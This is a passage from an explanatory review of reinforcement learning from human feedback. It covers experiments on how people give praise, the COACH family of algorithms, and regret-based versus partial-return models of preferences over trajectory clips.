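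The participants also rated how good the dog was at the end of each day. These ratings closely followed the dog's true ability, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two versions. So people can keep track of a learner's policy from its behaviour alone. Judging by advantage requires this ability, which the virtual-dog experiment did not test. The participants were less accurate about how much the dog had improved since the day before. Ho and colleagues first reported a correlation of 0.85 for these judgements of improvement in the eight-day experiment, but the 2019 article gives 0.44 for the same experiment and 0.49 for the longer one.

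#### When the pupil exploits the praise

In all these experiments the dog's behaviour was fixed, so a careless incentive had no consequences. A teacher who saw her pupil running in circles for praise might quickly learn to withhold it. Ho and colleagues tested this in three further experiments with 180 people each, in which the pupil learned from feedback as it was given, over ten days of up to ten steps each. Some participants taught one of four learners that tried to maximise reward, while others taught one of two that treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind, as Advise and SABL do.

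People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but generally only the learners that treated feedback as evidence finished the task by entering the house. The others stayed outside and kept receiving praise. Simulated teachers, however, succeeded with all six learners by giving a large reward for reaching the house by the path and punishing steps backwards or into the garden.

People did not adopt this strategy. They praised intermediate steps as much for a learner that was exploiting the praise as for one that was not. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the learners that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The third experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to keep off a white carpet, and the results were similar. By contrast, Knox and Stone's maze trainers became more critical when their robots looked far ahead.

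People seem to think of punishment similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people give approval as a reward for the learner to accumulate, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the grid so that a reasonable teacher who used feedback as a message would create a cycle, and that incentives and messages are not the only possibilities. They also point out that incentives and messages can't be fully separate. If a biscuit were an arbitrary sign, people could just as well use it to mean "wrong", but nobody would.

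### Improvement over habit, or agreement with a target

Feedback about the target behaviour compares an action with what the teacher eventually wants the learner to do. If the learner's habits change but the goal does not, this feedback stays the same for a given step, while the step's policy-relative advantage changes. Feedback based on the target therefore differs from feedback based on advantage when a step is wrong but better than the learner's usual behaviour, and when a learner that always gets a step right does so again.

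| Step being judged | If people report advantage | If people report agreement with the target | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed step by a learner that used to do worse | Positive | Negative | Mean of +9.8 on a scale to 50 |
| The same step by a learner that always takes it | Zero | Negative | Mean of −18.3 |
| The same step by a learner that used to do better | Negative, lowest of the three | Negative, same as the others | Mean of −10.8 |
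| Correct step while the learner improves | Falls towards zero | Stays positive and constant | Fell, but stayed positive |
| Correct step after seven perfect days | About zero | Positive | 0.43 on a scale to 1 |

The first row supports the advantage reading and the second supports the target reading. The third does not help much, because both readings predict its negative marks and the experiment could not reliably distinguish those marks from the ones in the second row. Praise for correct steps fell more than it would if feedback were a fixed message, but less than it would if feedback were an advantage. Participants tracked the dog's ability well, so uncertainty about its habits can't easily explain the remaining praise. But people tend to lean towards praise anyway, and some of it may just have been encouragement.

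Reward cycles also count against a literal advantage reading. If nothing is random and later rewards don't shrink, the advantage of a step is its reward plus the change in state value. Around a loop, the value ends where it started, so the changes cancel out:

Σ A^π(s,a) = Σ [r + V^π(s′) − V^π(s)] = Σ r

The advantages therefore add up to the total reward the task gives for going round the loop. The instructions didn't suggest that walking in circles was worth anything, so the total should have been zero or negative. But the marks for the six-step loop added up to +1.20 in the first experiment and +0.67 in the eight-day one. The argument assumes that the trainer's estimate of the dog's policy stays the same around the loop, which is doubtful when every step comes from a different dog but more plausible within a single day with one dog. A small bonus for encouragement would also be enough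 to make the total positive, since 0.2 per step over six steps comes to 1.2. People may still compare the dog with its past behaviour, but their marks can't be exact advantages.

These readings come from overlapping groups of researchers. Ho and Littman worked on both the virtual-dog experiment and the studies of communication. With MacGlashan and others, they also wrote *Social is special* (2017), which sets out a theory of teaching through feedback. In the 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues conceded that their simple model of messages did not fully explain why praise declined. They suggested extending it to include what the teacher thinks the learner has already learned.

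They also suggested that people who praised any step on the path may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path" and leaving the full route for later. This would also explain the signs of the marks in the virtual-dog experiment. A bad dog must first learn to keep off the green, and the "alright" step fits that lesson. An alright or good dog has already learned this, so its lesson is the shortest route, and the same step is wrong. The idea therefore predicts one positive mark and two negative ones, but not a zero for the alright dog or a harsher mark for the good one. However, this explanation comes after the fact, and a teacher who can switch lessons could produce many other patterns. Testing it would require asking trainers what they meant to teach at each step, or telling them what to teach, and then checking whether their marks followed the current lesson or the dog's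 past behaviour.

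## COACH: approval used as the advantage of the current policy

A trainer whose standard changes with the learner's behaviour is a problem for any method that stores her feedback as permanent facts about actions. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues proposed alongside their virtual-dog experiment, uses each piece of feedback as it arrives, without storing it. It treats the feedback as a policy-relative advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the learner's current behaviour.

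### How a person's mark replaces the critic

COACH is a policy gradient method. Such methods describe a policy by a list of adjustable numbers, θ, and repeatedly change these numbers in the direction that raises the expected return, ρ, fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues start from a formula for this direction that Richard Sutton and others published in 1999:

∇ρ = Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate at which a quantity changes with each number in θ, and d^π(s) is how often the learner visits state s, with later visits counting for less. In words, the learner should shift probability towards actions with high action values, especially in the states it visits most.

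The sum covers every state and action, but the learner can follow it one step at a time. If it acts on its own policy, states and actions come up with the right frequencies, so after each step it can make the change

Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where α is the step size. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the fact that common actions get more of these changes than rare ones. The number f must have an expected value of Q^π(s,a) − v(s), where v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action. This term drops out because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1:

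Σₐ ∇π(a|s) v(s) = v(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, the policy is the actor, and f comes from a critic, which keeps a running estimate of state values. After each step, the critic calculates r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the step went than expected. If the critic's values are accurate, this number equals the advantage A^π(s,a) on average. MacGlashan and colleagues reason that if a person's feedback is already the advantage, the algorithm can use it as f without a critic.

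Suppose a learner on the map with three routes no longer takes the mud and chooses between the direct route and the detour with equal probability. Its state value is −3, so the direct route has an advantage of +1 and the detour −1. The learner keeps one number for each route and applies the logistic rule to the gap between them, with α = 0.1. The +1 for taking the direct route and the −1 for taking the detour both move the gap by 0.1 in favour of the direct route, so the probability of choosing it rises from 0.5 to about 0.525 in either case.

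COACH never builds a model of the trainer's approval, as TAMER does, and has no reward function to maximise.

### Three patterns that animal trainers use

MacGlashan and colleagues also chose the advantage because it reproduces three patterns of feedback that behaviour analysts recommend. All three appear when the learner on the map gradually improves:

| How often the learner takes the mud, the detour and the direct route | Mark for the mud | Mark for the detour | Mark for the direct route |
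|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | −1.4 | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | −6.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | −7.8 | −1.8 | +0.2 |

Praise for the direct route fades as the learner adopts it, which behaviour analysts call diminishing returns. MacGlashan and colleagues value this because the trainer has less and less to do and never has to announce that training is over. Within each row, the size of a mark matches the size of the improvement or lapse, so the trainer's strongest reactions fall on the behaviour that most needs to change. And the mark for the detour turns from praise to criticism, so the learner always has a direction to move in, even if it would take far too long to find the best behaviour by trying things out. (Behaviour analysts call this last pattern policy shaping. It has nothing to do with the paper of that name by Griffith and colleagues.)

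TAMER cannot account for the first or last of these patterns, because it treats the feedback for a given action as fixed.

### A robot that chooses every 33 milliseconds

The basic update assumes that the trainer marks every step at once, with a number of any size. Real-time COACH relaxes this. The trainer presses buttons with fixed values, and the algorithm adds up presses that come in quick succession. It assumes that she is reacting to what happened d steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, e, a fading record of recent choices, so that one mark can change the probability of several of them:

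e ← λe + ∇π(aₖ|sₖ) / π(aₖ|sₖ), where k = t − d

θ ← θ + α f e

The decay λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far back the credit reaches. Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different decays, and the trainer selects one by pressing its button. If she presses nothing, f is zero and the policy doesn't change.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it drove forward or back, turned left or right, or did nothing. The trainer, one of the co-authors, used a games controller with buttons for −1, +1 and +4. The delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For the −1 and +1 buttons, λ was 0.95, so credit halved about every half a second. For the +4 button, λ was 0.9999, so an action taken two minutes earlier still received about 70 per cent of the credit.

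The trainer taught five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Three only required the robot to react to the ball: following it, approaching it when far but backing away when close, and turning away from it when far but backing away when close. The other two built on earlier lessons. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach each object and then turn away, one object at a time. To make it drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived.

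With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking it. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the compound ones. The lure method depends on crediting a long stretch of past behaviour, which TAMER cannot do, and the robot tended to forget one lesson while learning the next.

This is a demonstration, and MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative. The only trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately used fading and proportional feedback, so the study does not show whether other people would do the same. The researchers also designed the image features by hand for these two objects. The robot ran a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, so its success does not test the exact rule in the derivation.

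### Unlearning "stay"

To explain the forgetting, MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which praising a behaviour reliably makes TAMER unlearn it. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught "stay" with many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, and then taught "forward" with the cylinder alone. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

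TAMER treats each piece of feedback as a sample of how much approval the action deserves. If it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward, feedback of 1 for staying is evidence that 5 was too high. If the correction lowers that prediction below 3, the robot moves forward. COACH uses the feedback itself as the advantage, without predicting approval, so any positive feedback makes the action just taken more likely.

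This favours COACH if a weak reward means "yes, still right", as it would from a trainer whose praise is fading. TAMER would respond correctly to a trainer who used a weak reward to mean "not as good as I thought", but COACH would not.

### How old marks can bring back a worse route

A similar failure can occur even when the trainer's feedback scale stays the same. Suppose a learner on the map always takes the mud until its trainer teaches it to take the detour. She reports exact advantages, so the first four detours receive +6 each. The detour is then the learner's usual route, and the next four receive 0. The learner then tries the direct route and receives +2. It adopts that route, and its next three trips receive 0.

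Every mark was correct when the trainer gave it. But the detour's eight marks average 3, and the direct route's four marks average 0.5. A learner that fits one fixed score to each action from all the marks it has received therefore goes back to the detour.

The learner may keep taking the detour for a long time. If the trainer keeps judging it against the direct route, each detour earns −2, and the learner must take nine more detours before their average drops below 0.5. If she instead accepts the detour as the learner's habit again and gives 0, it takes 41. Giving recent marks more weight helps, but not always enough. If estimates start at zero and move a fifth of the way towards each new mark, the detour's estimate is still higher, at about 1.45 compared with 0.2 for the direct route.

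COACH does not have this problem, because it never compares marks from different stages of training. It might need more than one +2 to leave the detour, but each would change the policy in the right direction, and the zeros that follow would not undo the change.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran a simulation in which a computer played the trainer. The learner had to cross a grid of eight squares by five to a goal worth +5, avoiding a row of squares worth −1 each. Three algorithms each learned from three types of feedback, 99 times per combination:

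| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did poorly (reasonable with λ = 0.9, though slower than Q-learning) |
| +1 for a correct action, plus bonuses and penalties for the goal and the squares to avoid | Did poorly, because of reward cycles | Best, by a small margin | Did well |
| Advantage over the learner's current policy | Struggled, and still did badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Very poor at first, and never improved in 29% of runs | Best |

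Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. Only COACH did well both with marks for correctness and with marks for improvement. The figure of 29 per cent needs a caveat because the researchers used a simplified TAMER that added each mark to a running total for the action, whereas Knox and Stone's original TAMER corrects a prediction. Old praise distorts a running total even more than it distorts a prediction. In the map example, a running total would give the detour 24 points and the direct route 2.

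### What the convergence claim requires

"Convergent" in COACH's name refers to its derivation, which shows that if the human feedback equals Q^π or A^π, the basic update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

In practice, the trainer can only estimate the learner's policy from what she sees. Ho and colleagues' participants judged a dog's ability far more accurately than its recent improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have studied whether people can tell that their feedback improved a policy less than how machines learn from that feedback.

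But the derivation tolerates more error than the convergence claim suggests, because v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action. The learner that tosses a coin between the direct route and the detour would, on average, learn the same thing from four quite different trainers:

| What the trainer reports | Mark for direct route | Mark for detour | Shift towards direct route after taking it | Shift after taking the detour | Average shift |
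|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-relative advantage | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Action value | −2 | −4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Improvement over the mud, which the learner has already given up | +8 | +6 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

The last trainer's knowledge of the learner's habits is completely out of date. Her marks do not bias learning, but they make it noisier, because a single +6 pushes the learner towards the worse route. Misjudging the learner's policy would do more harm in a task where an action's value depends on what the learner does next.

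So COACH does not need people to report policy-relative advantage. A robot learning with COACH is not evidence that they do, because it could have learned from a trainer with a fixed standard.

This tolerance fails if the out-of-date trainer has only a +1 and a −1 button. She then gives +1 to both routes, so the two shifts cancel on average and the learner makes no progress.

Eligibility traces are a more serious limit. With a trace, an action also gets credit for marks that arrive later. This does no harm if the marks are exact policy-relative advantages. Each is measured against the learner's own average, so later marks average zero whatever the learner does now. The marks of the other three trainers in the table do not average zero, so they would not cancel. If a trainer adds a little encouragement to every mark, a learner with a long trace can gain by making the task last longer, and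 reward cycles can return. Lengthening the trace to credit longer stretches of behaviour therefore makes the learner less tolerant of different trainers.

### Episodic COACH

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines how COACH responds to three trainers. The first reports the reward for the step, the second gives 1 if the action matches her target policy and 0 otherwise, and the third reports the action's advantage relative to the current policy.

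Their main objection is that COACH ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, a learner can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for an immediate 10. Going left is better only if γ is above 0.6. A version of COACH that gives full credit for all later feedback behaves as though γ were 1, so it always goes left. The trace's decay can partly correct this by shrinking the credit for later rewards. But COACH also gives a change made at step 10 the same weight as one made at step 0, whereas the expected return it is supposed to maximise gives later states less weight. If each state has its own parameters, this mostly affects the speed of learning. If states share parameters, as they did on the TurtleBot, it can change which policy the learner settles on.

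Shah and colleagues conclude that COACH may settle on a poor policy when feedback encodes reward or whether an action is correct. They also include advantage feedback in their abstract's version of this claim, but in their analysis of that case they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH should converge.

Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), drops λ and instead multiplies each mark by γᵗ, where t counts the steps since the episode began:

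e ← e + ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

If the marks are rewards, rearranging the sum of these updates credits each action with the discounted total of its own mark and all later ones. The expected value of that total is Q^π, so E-COACH follows the same gradient on average as REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm. If the marks are advantages, the later ones average zero, so the expected total is just the action's own advantage. In both cases, Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although better policies are close by, but they do not prove that it finds the best policy.

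The proof for correct-action marks is weaker. It assumes that E-COACH ends up near a policy that collects the most marks, which local convergence does not guarantee. It also assumes that this policy is the trainer's target, because following the target earns 1 at every step forever. The second assumption fails if the marks stop when the task is done. With γ = 0.9, a robot two squares from its goal earns 1.9 by walking straight there and about 5.3 by stepping forward and back indefinitely. The same problem occurred in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation, where a Q-learning agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting +1s.

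Shah and colleagues also ran E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER ten times each on a ten-by-ten grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three types of feedback, while TAMER did badly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages. No people took part, so the results show only how the algorithms respond to feedback that follows a formula exactly.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

COACH relied on features that the researchers had designed for the TurtleBot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these with a neural network that took pixels from the video game Minecraft as input. They first trained part of the network to compress 10,000 Minecraft images, then froze that part so that human feedback only had to adjust two small layers.

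Two authors trained the learner with marks of −1 and +1. In one task it had to find a gold block in a room of 10 by 10 squares, and in the other it had to walk clockwise around the edge. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 marks. Over five trials of the first task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached the block consistently after a few attempts, while the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action. Over three trials of the second, Deep COACH walked around the edge but occasionally cut through the middle. Deep TAMER stopped often, and in some trials it lost what it had learned and never recovered.

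Deep COACH stores each mark with up to ten steps that led to it, then reuses it in later updates. Each stored step is weighted by the current policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the policy's probability when the action was taken. This corrects for how often the learner now takes the action, but the mark still compares the action with the learner's old behaviour. On the map, a stored +6 for the detour would have less weight once the learner preferred the direct route, but it would still make the detour more likely.

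D-COACH, a different method with a similar name, has the same problem. The person corrects the robot's action, for example by asking for a sharper turn, rather than grading it. Each correction is relative to what the robot did at the time, so old corrections can push the policy the wrong way, as *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains. D-COACH therefore keeps only recent ones.

Arumugam and colleagues observed that trainers gave feedback less often as Deep COACH improved, and took this as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy. But trainers might also give less feedback simply because the agent makes fewer mistakes, even if they judge it by the same standard throughout. Feedback to Deep TAMER declined too.

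The early feedback fits the advantage interpretation badly. In any state, exact advantages average zero over the learner's own choices, so praise and criticism should balance, but the great majority of the feedback was negative at the start. Deep COACH also always takes its most probable action, to make its behaviour easier to follow. A trainer who compared it only with its visible habits would have almost no feedback to give, since every action would match those habits. The two trainers were apparently comparing it with the behaviour they wanted.

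### Recent ways to handle a moving standard

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suspect, like MacGlashan and colleagues, that people reward a learner early on for trying things and later penalise it for the same behaviour. They used recordings of 50 people who each gave continuous marks to learners in three video games. One person's marks for similar-looking behaviour varied widely, especially in two of the games. Ji and Chen take this as support for their hypothesis, but their plots don't show whether the high marks came first, so ordinary inconsistency could produce the same variation.

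*Pref-GUIDE* offers a remedy that does not depend on the cause. It compares marks only within the same five-second window, when the trainer's standard has probably not changed much. Ten marks give 45 pairs, and the method treats a pair as a tie if its marks differ by less than 5 per cent of the range. It then fits a reward function to these comparisons with the logistic choice rule, so the learner can keep training after the trainer leaves.

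On the map, this would correct the ranking that averaging gets wrong. It would compare the detour's early +6s only with the 0s that the mud earned at the time, and the direct route's +2 only with the detour's later 0s. Together these comparisons put the direct route first, the detour second and the mud last.

In Ji and Chen's experiments, learners trained on such comparisons did better than learners trained to predict the raw marks when the person's feedback was good. A version that pooled many people's judgements still performed well when trainers varied in quality. In the more complex games, it outperformed learners trained on expert-written rewards.

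*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is closer to COACH, because it estimates the current policy's advantage and uses the estimate in a policy gradient. For each state and action, raters compare one run that begins with that action and another that follows the current policy from the same state. The two runs stand in for Q^π and V^π, so raters see the baseline and don't have to remember how the learner usually behaves, as a COACH trainer must.

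Part of the method's error comes from the limited number of raters, M, and shrinks in proportion to √(log M / M). Going from 10 raters to 100 cuts this part by a little more than half. The algorithm asks every rater about every combination of state and action in each round, which is feasible in a small environment whose states and actions can all be listed, but not on a robot with a camera.

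## Comparisons of behaviour: partial return against regret

A rater comparing two short clips may care more about where each one leads than about what happens in it. To learn from her choice, a designer has to decide whether it reflects only the rewards inside the clips or the quality of the learner's decisions.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that it reflects the rewards inside. They put the partial returns of the two segments, R₁ and R₂, into the logistic rule:

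P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

By 2022 nearly all research on learning from comparisons used this formula. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed scoring the segments by regret instead:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

### Two steps towards the goal, two steps away

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and a learner stands ten steps from its goal on an open grid. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 0.5 that the rater prefers the first clip.

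Regret is measured against the optimal value, which is −10 at the start square. A step away from the goal gives a reward of −1 and leaves 11 steps to go, so its action value is −12, which is 2 below the optimal value. The second step away adds another 2, for a total regret of 4. The steps towards the goal add no regret. The regret formula therefore gives the walk towards the goal a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98 of being preferred. Knox and colleagues, who also use this pair of clips in their 2023 paper, suspect that most readers will agree with the regret formula's prediction.

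If chance plays no part in the task, regret has a simpler form, because the state values between the first and the last cancel when the steps are added up:

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

For the walk away, the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. This formula combines the partial return with the values of the states where the clip begins and ends.

Those two terms can reverse a preference as well as break a tie. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within its clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return even though its car is about to hit the wall.

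Christiano and colleagues asked raters to judge something close to partial return. Raters were told to pick the clip in which better things happened, to judge only what they saw, and (for video games) to ignore how the player had got into its situation. Yet in Enduro, a driving game about overtaking other cars, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also trained players on simulated raters, who always chose the clip with the higher score and declared a tie if the scores were equal. Enduro was hard to learn from the simulated answers, but human answers produced a better player than training the same algorithm on the game's real score. This suggests that people looked beyond the clip despite their instructions, but Enduro is only one game, and in most of the others human answers did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.

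### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two formulas directly on a task whose true rewards they knew, so that they could calculate both scores for every clip. In the task, a delivery van moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin that adds 1 point and stays there after the van collects it, and others hold a roadblock that subtracts a further 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the trip. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. This deliberately made it a hard test for the regret formula, which assumes that raters can recognise the best decisions.

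The researchers recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the rewards as dollar amounts. The goal was to make the van's trip as profitable as possible. Subjects drove the van on practice maps and then twice on the real one. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

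The researchers removed 58 of the 143 subjects for doing too badly on a test of the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it didn't. That left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences. The filter is severe, but it does not obviously favour either formula, since a collision inside a clip gets a very bad score under both.

Knox and colleagues first tested whether the values of a clip's first and last states affect people's choices. They took pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount, so that the partial-return formula predicted the same choice probability for every pair. They then checked whether people favoured the clip with the better change in state value, meaning the value of its last state minus the value of its first. Only two fixed differences, −1 and −2, had enough varied data. For both, the rank correlation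 between the change in state value and people's choices was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001), so the subjects did take into account where the clips began or ended.

#### A modest gain in fit

Knox and colleagues next compared how well each formula predicted answers they had held back. They gave each formula one adjustable scale to account for noise in people's answers. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, and converts it into the typical probability the formula gave to the subject's answer.

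| Formula | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Partial return and both state values, weighted freely | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any formula of this kind. The gap between partial return's loss of 0.62 and regret's 0.57 is small per answer, but over 1,812 answers it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap depends on which clips people saw. Knox and colleagues chose many pairs for which the two formulas predicted opposite choices, and the gap might well be smaller on randomly chosen clips.

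Adding a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve the fit of any of the formulas.

The last row of the table comes from a formula that learns how much weight people give to each part of a clip. If the weight on partial return is 1, the weights come out like this:

| | First state's value | Partial return | Last state's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people judge by partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
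| If people judge by regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the 1,812 preferences | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People counted the prospects at the end of a clip almost as heavily as the rewards inside it. But they adjusted for the starting point only about half as much as regret requires, so they gave a van some credit for starting in a good place. A formula that ignores the starting point is no closer to the fitted weights, though. When Knox and colleagues used such a formula to learn reward functions, regret did as well or better.

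Before rescaling, the fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, which also indicates how noisy the subjects were. In the two-step example, the clips start in the same place and have the same partial return, but their end points differ in value by 4. With the fitted weights, a rater would choose the walk towards the goal with probability 0.78, compared with 0.5 under partial return and 0.98 under the regret formula without a scale.

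### From the answers to a driving policy

Predicting people's choices more accurately helps a designer if it also leads to better behaviour from the agent. Knox and colleagues used each formula to infer a reward function from the answers, calculated the best policy for that function, and measured how much reward the policy earned under the true reward function.

This search takes a lot of computation for regret, because the formula uses the optimal values for every reward function the algorithm tries. Finding them would normally mean solving the task again each time. The researchers avoided this by preparing 70 policies in advance and recording counts of what each one encounters from every square, such as moves, coins and roadblocks. A policy's value under any candidate rewards is then a weighted sum of these counts, and the highest value among the policies approximates the optimal value.

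On the map with three routes, for example, trying a reward of +5 for the step through mud gives the routes values of −2, −4 and +4, so the optimal value is +4 and no new planning is needed to find it. In the delivery task, Knox and colleagues left out any policy that was also optimal for the true rewards, so the algorithm could not simply find the answer in its collection.

They split the 1,812 preferences into equal-sized samples, repeated this for several sample sizes, and learned from each sample separately. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 181 or more preferences per sample, both formulas always produced near-optimal driving, although the policies learned with regret nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 91 preferences, learning with regret produced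 near-optimal driving more often than learning with partial return. The difference in scores was statistically significant at about 91 preferences (p = 0.007) and about 36 (p = 0.003), but not at 18 (p = 0.076).

The learned rewards were also tested on 100 other delivery maps with the same true rewards. Regret did about as well as partial return at some sample sizes and better at the rest. The largest differences were at about 91 and 362 answers, where partial return failed to reach near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as regret.

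The data in these comparisons favour partial return, because the researchers collected extra preferences to help it. Their first round of 1,437 preferences produced a score of 0.999 with regret and −12.7 with partial return, which is far worse than driving at random. They then added pairs in which only one clip reached the end of a trip, and pairs in which the two clips ended at different times. When they later removed just the clips that ended early, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. They attribute this failure to partial return's inability to identify a constant added to every reward. With the extra pairs included, regret's main advantage is that it needs fewer preferences.

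### How far the human evidence reaches

All of the human data come from one grid and one set of rewards. The researchers had taught the subjects those rewards, which made it possible to calculate regret and check the learned policies. When a person judges a robot by her own tastes, her rewards aren't written down, so nobody else can calculate her regret. The subjects' training may also have encouraged them to think about where a clip was heading, since it presented the whole trip's profit as the goal. Christiano and colleagues' raters were told nearly the opposite, so the instructions may account for some of the difference in how people judged.

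The van's moves also involved no chance, and in such a task regret is exactly the negative of the change in expected return. Change in expected return measures how much a clip improved the learner's prospects, whether by skill or by luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how the two measures can differ by adding tunnels to the delivery grid. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. A van that takes this risk and comes out in a good spot has made a poor decision with an excellent result. It scores better on change in expected return, while a van that drove sensibly by road scores better on regret. The 2022 preferences fit both accounts equally well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and on how the question is put.

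Little independent evidence confirms this result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also worked on the 2022 study, still cite its dataset as the evidence that regret describes people better. Other researchers accept the criticism of partial return but have not adopted regret. *SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from comparisons without a reward model, uses a score between partial return and regret that includes a version of the action value. It assumes that raters can see from the clips how the learner tends to behave and can extrapolate from that, but not that they know the best possible behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes bootstrapped return, which also does not require raters to know the optimal policy. Both proposals make plausible assumptions about what raters could know, but how people choose on other tasks still has to be tested.

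### What perfect answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues also make a normative argument for regret. They imagine a rater who follows one of the formulas exactly and compares every possible pair of clips of some fixed length, infinitely many times. The learner looks for the reward functions and discount factors that best fit her answers. A preference model is *identifiable* if, for every task and clip length, all the best fits have the same optimal policies as the rewards she had in mind.

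The regret model has this property. The proof takes four steps:

1. With unlimited answers, a best-fitting reward function must reproduce the rater's probabilities for every pair. It therefore ranks all the clips by regret in the same order as the true rewards do.
2. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in a clip is optimal. The clips tied for first place are therefore exactly those that contain no mistakes.
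3. An action is optimal in a given state exactly when the learner takes it there in one of these faultless clips.
4. The learned rewards and the true rewards have the same clips in first place, so they have the same optimal actions in every state, and the same optimal policies.

The argument works for any rule, logistic or not, that gives the clip with less regret a probability above one half and gives clips with equal regret the same probability. It also works if the rater never makes a mistake. It succeeds because zero regret means the same thing in every task. The highest partial return means only that no other clip of that length collected more reward, and the learner may have collected less reward later as a result.

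A rater can only rank clips by regret if she already knows which actions are best, so the solution that the learner gets from her answers is one she has already found. The guarantee also covers only the task that the clips came from. On the map with three routes, an error-free rater ranks the routes in the same order whether the penalty for mud is 9 or 20, since the direct route is best and the muddy one is worst in both cases. But on a new map where the only alternative to the muddy route is a dry road of 15 steps, the learner should go through the mud if the penalty is 9 and take the road if it is 20. It can't work out which to do from her rankings on the first map.

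#### A gamble that partial return cannot price

Partial return fails the test of identifiability even in a very small task. A learner makes one choice, either playing safe and receiving 0 or taking a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. The learner should gamble if the prize is 11, because the average return is then 0.5, but should play safe if the prize is 9, because the average return from gambling is then −0.5.

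Suppose the rater compares one-step clips without ever making a mistake:

| | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
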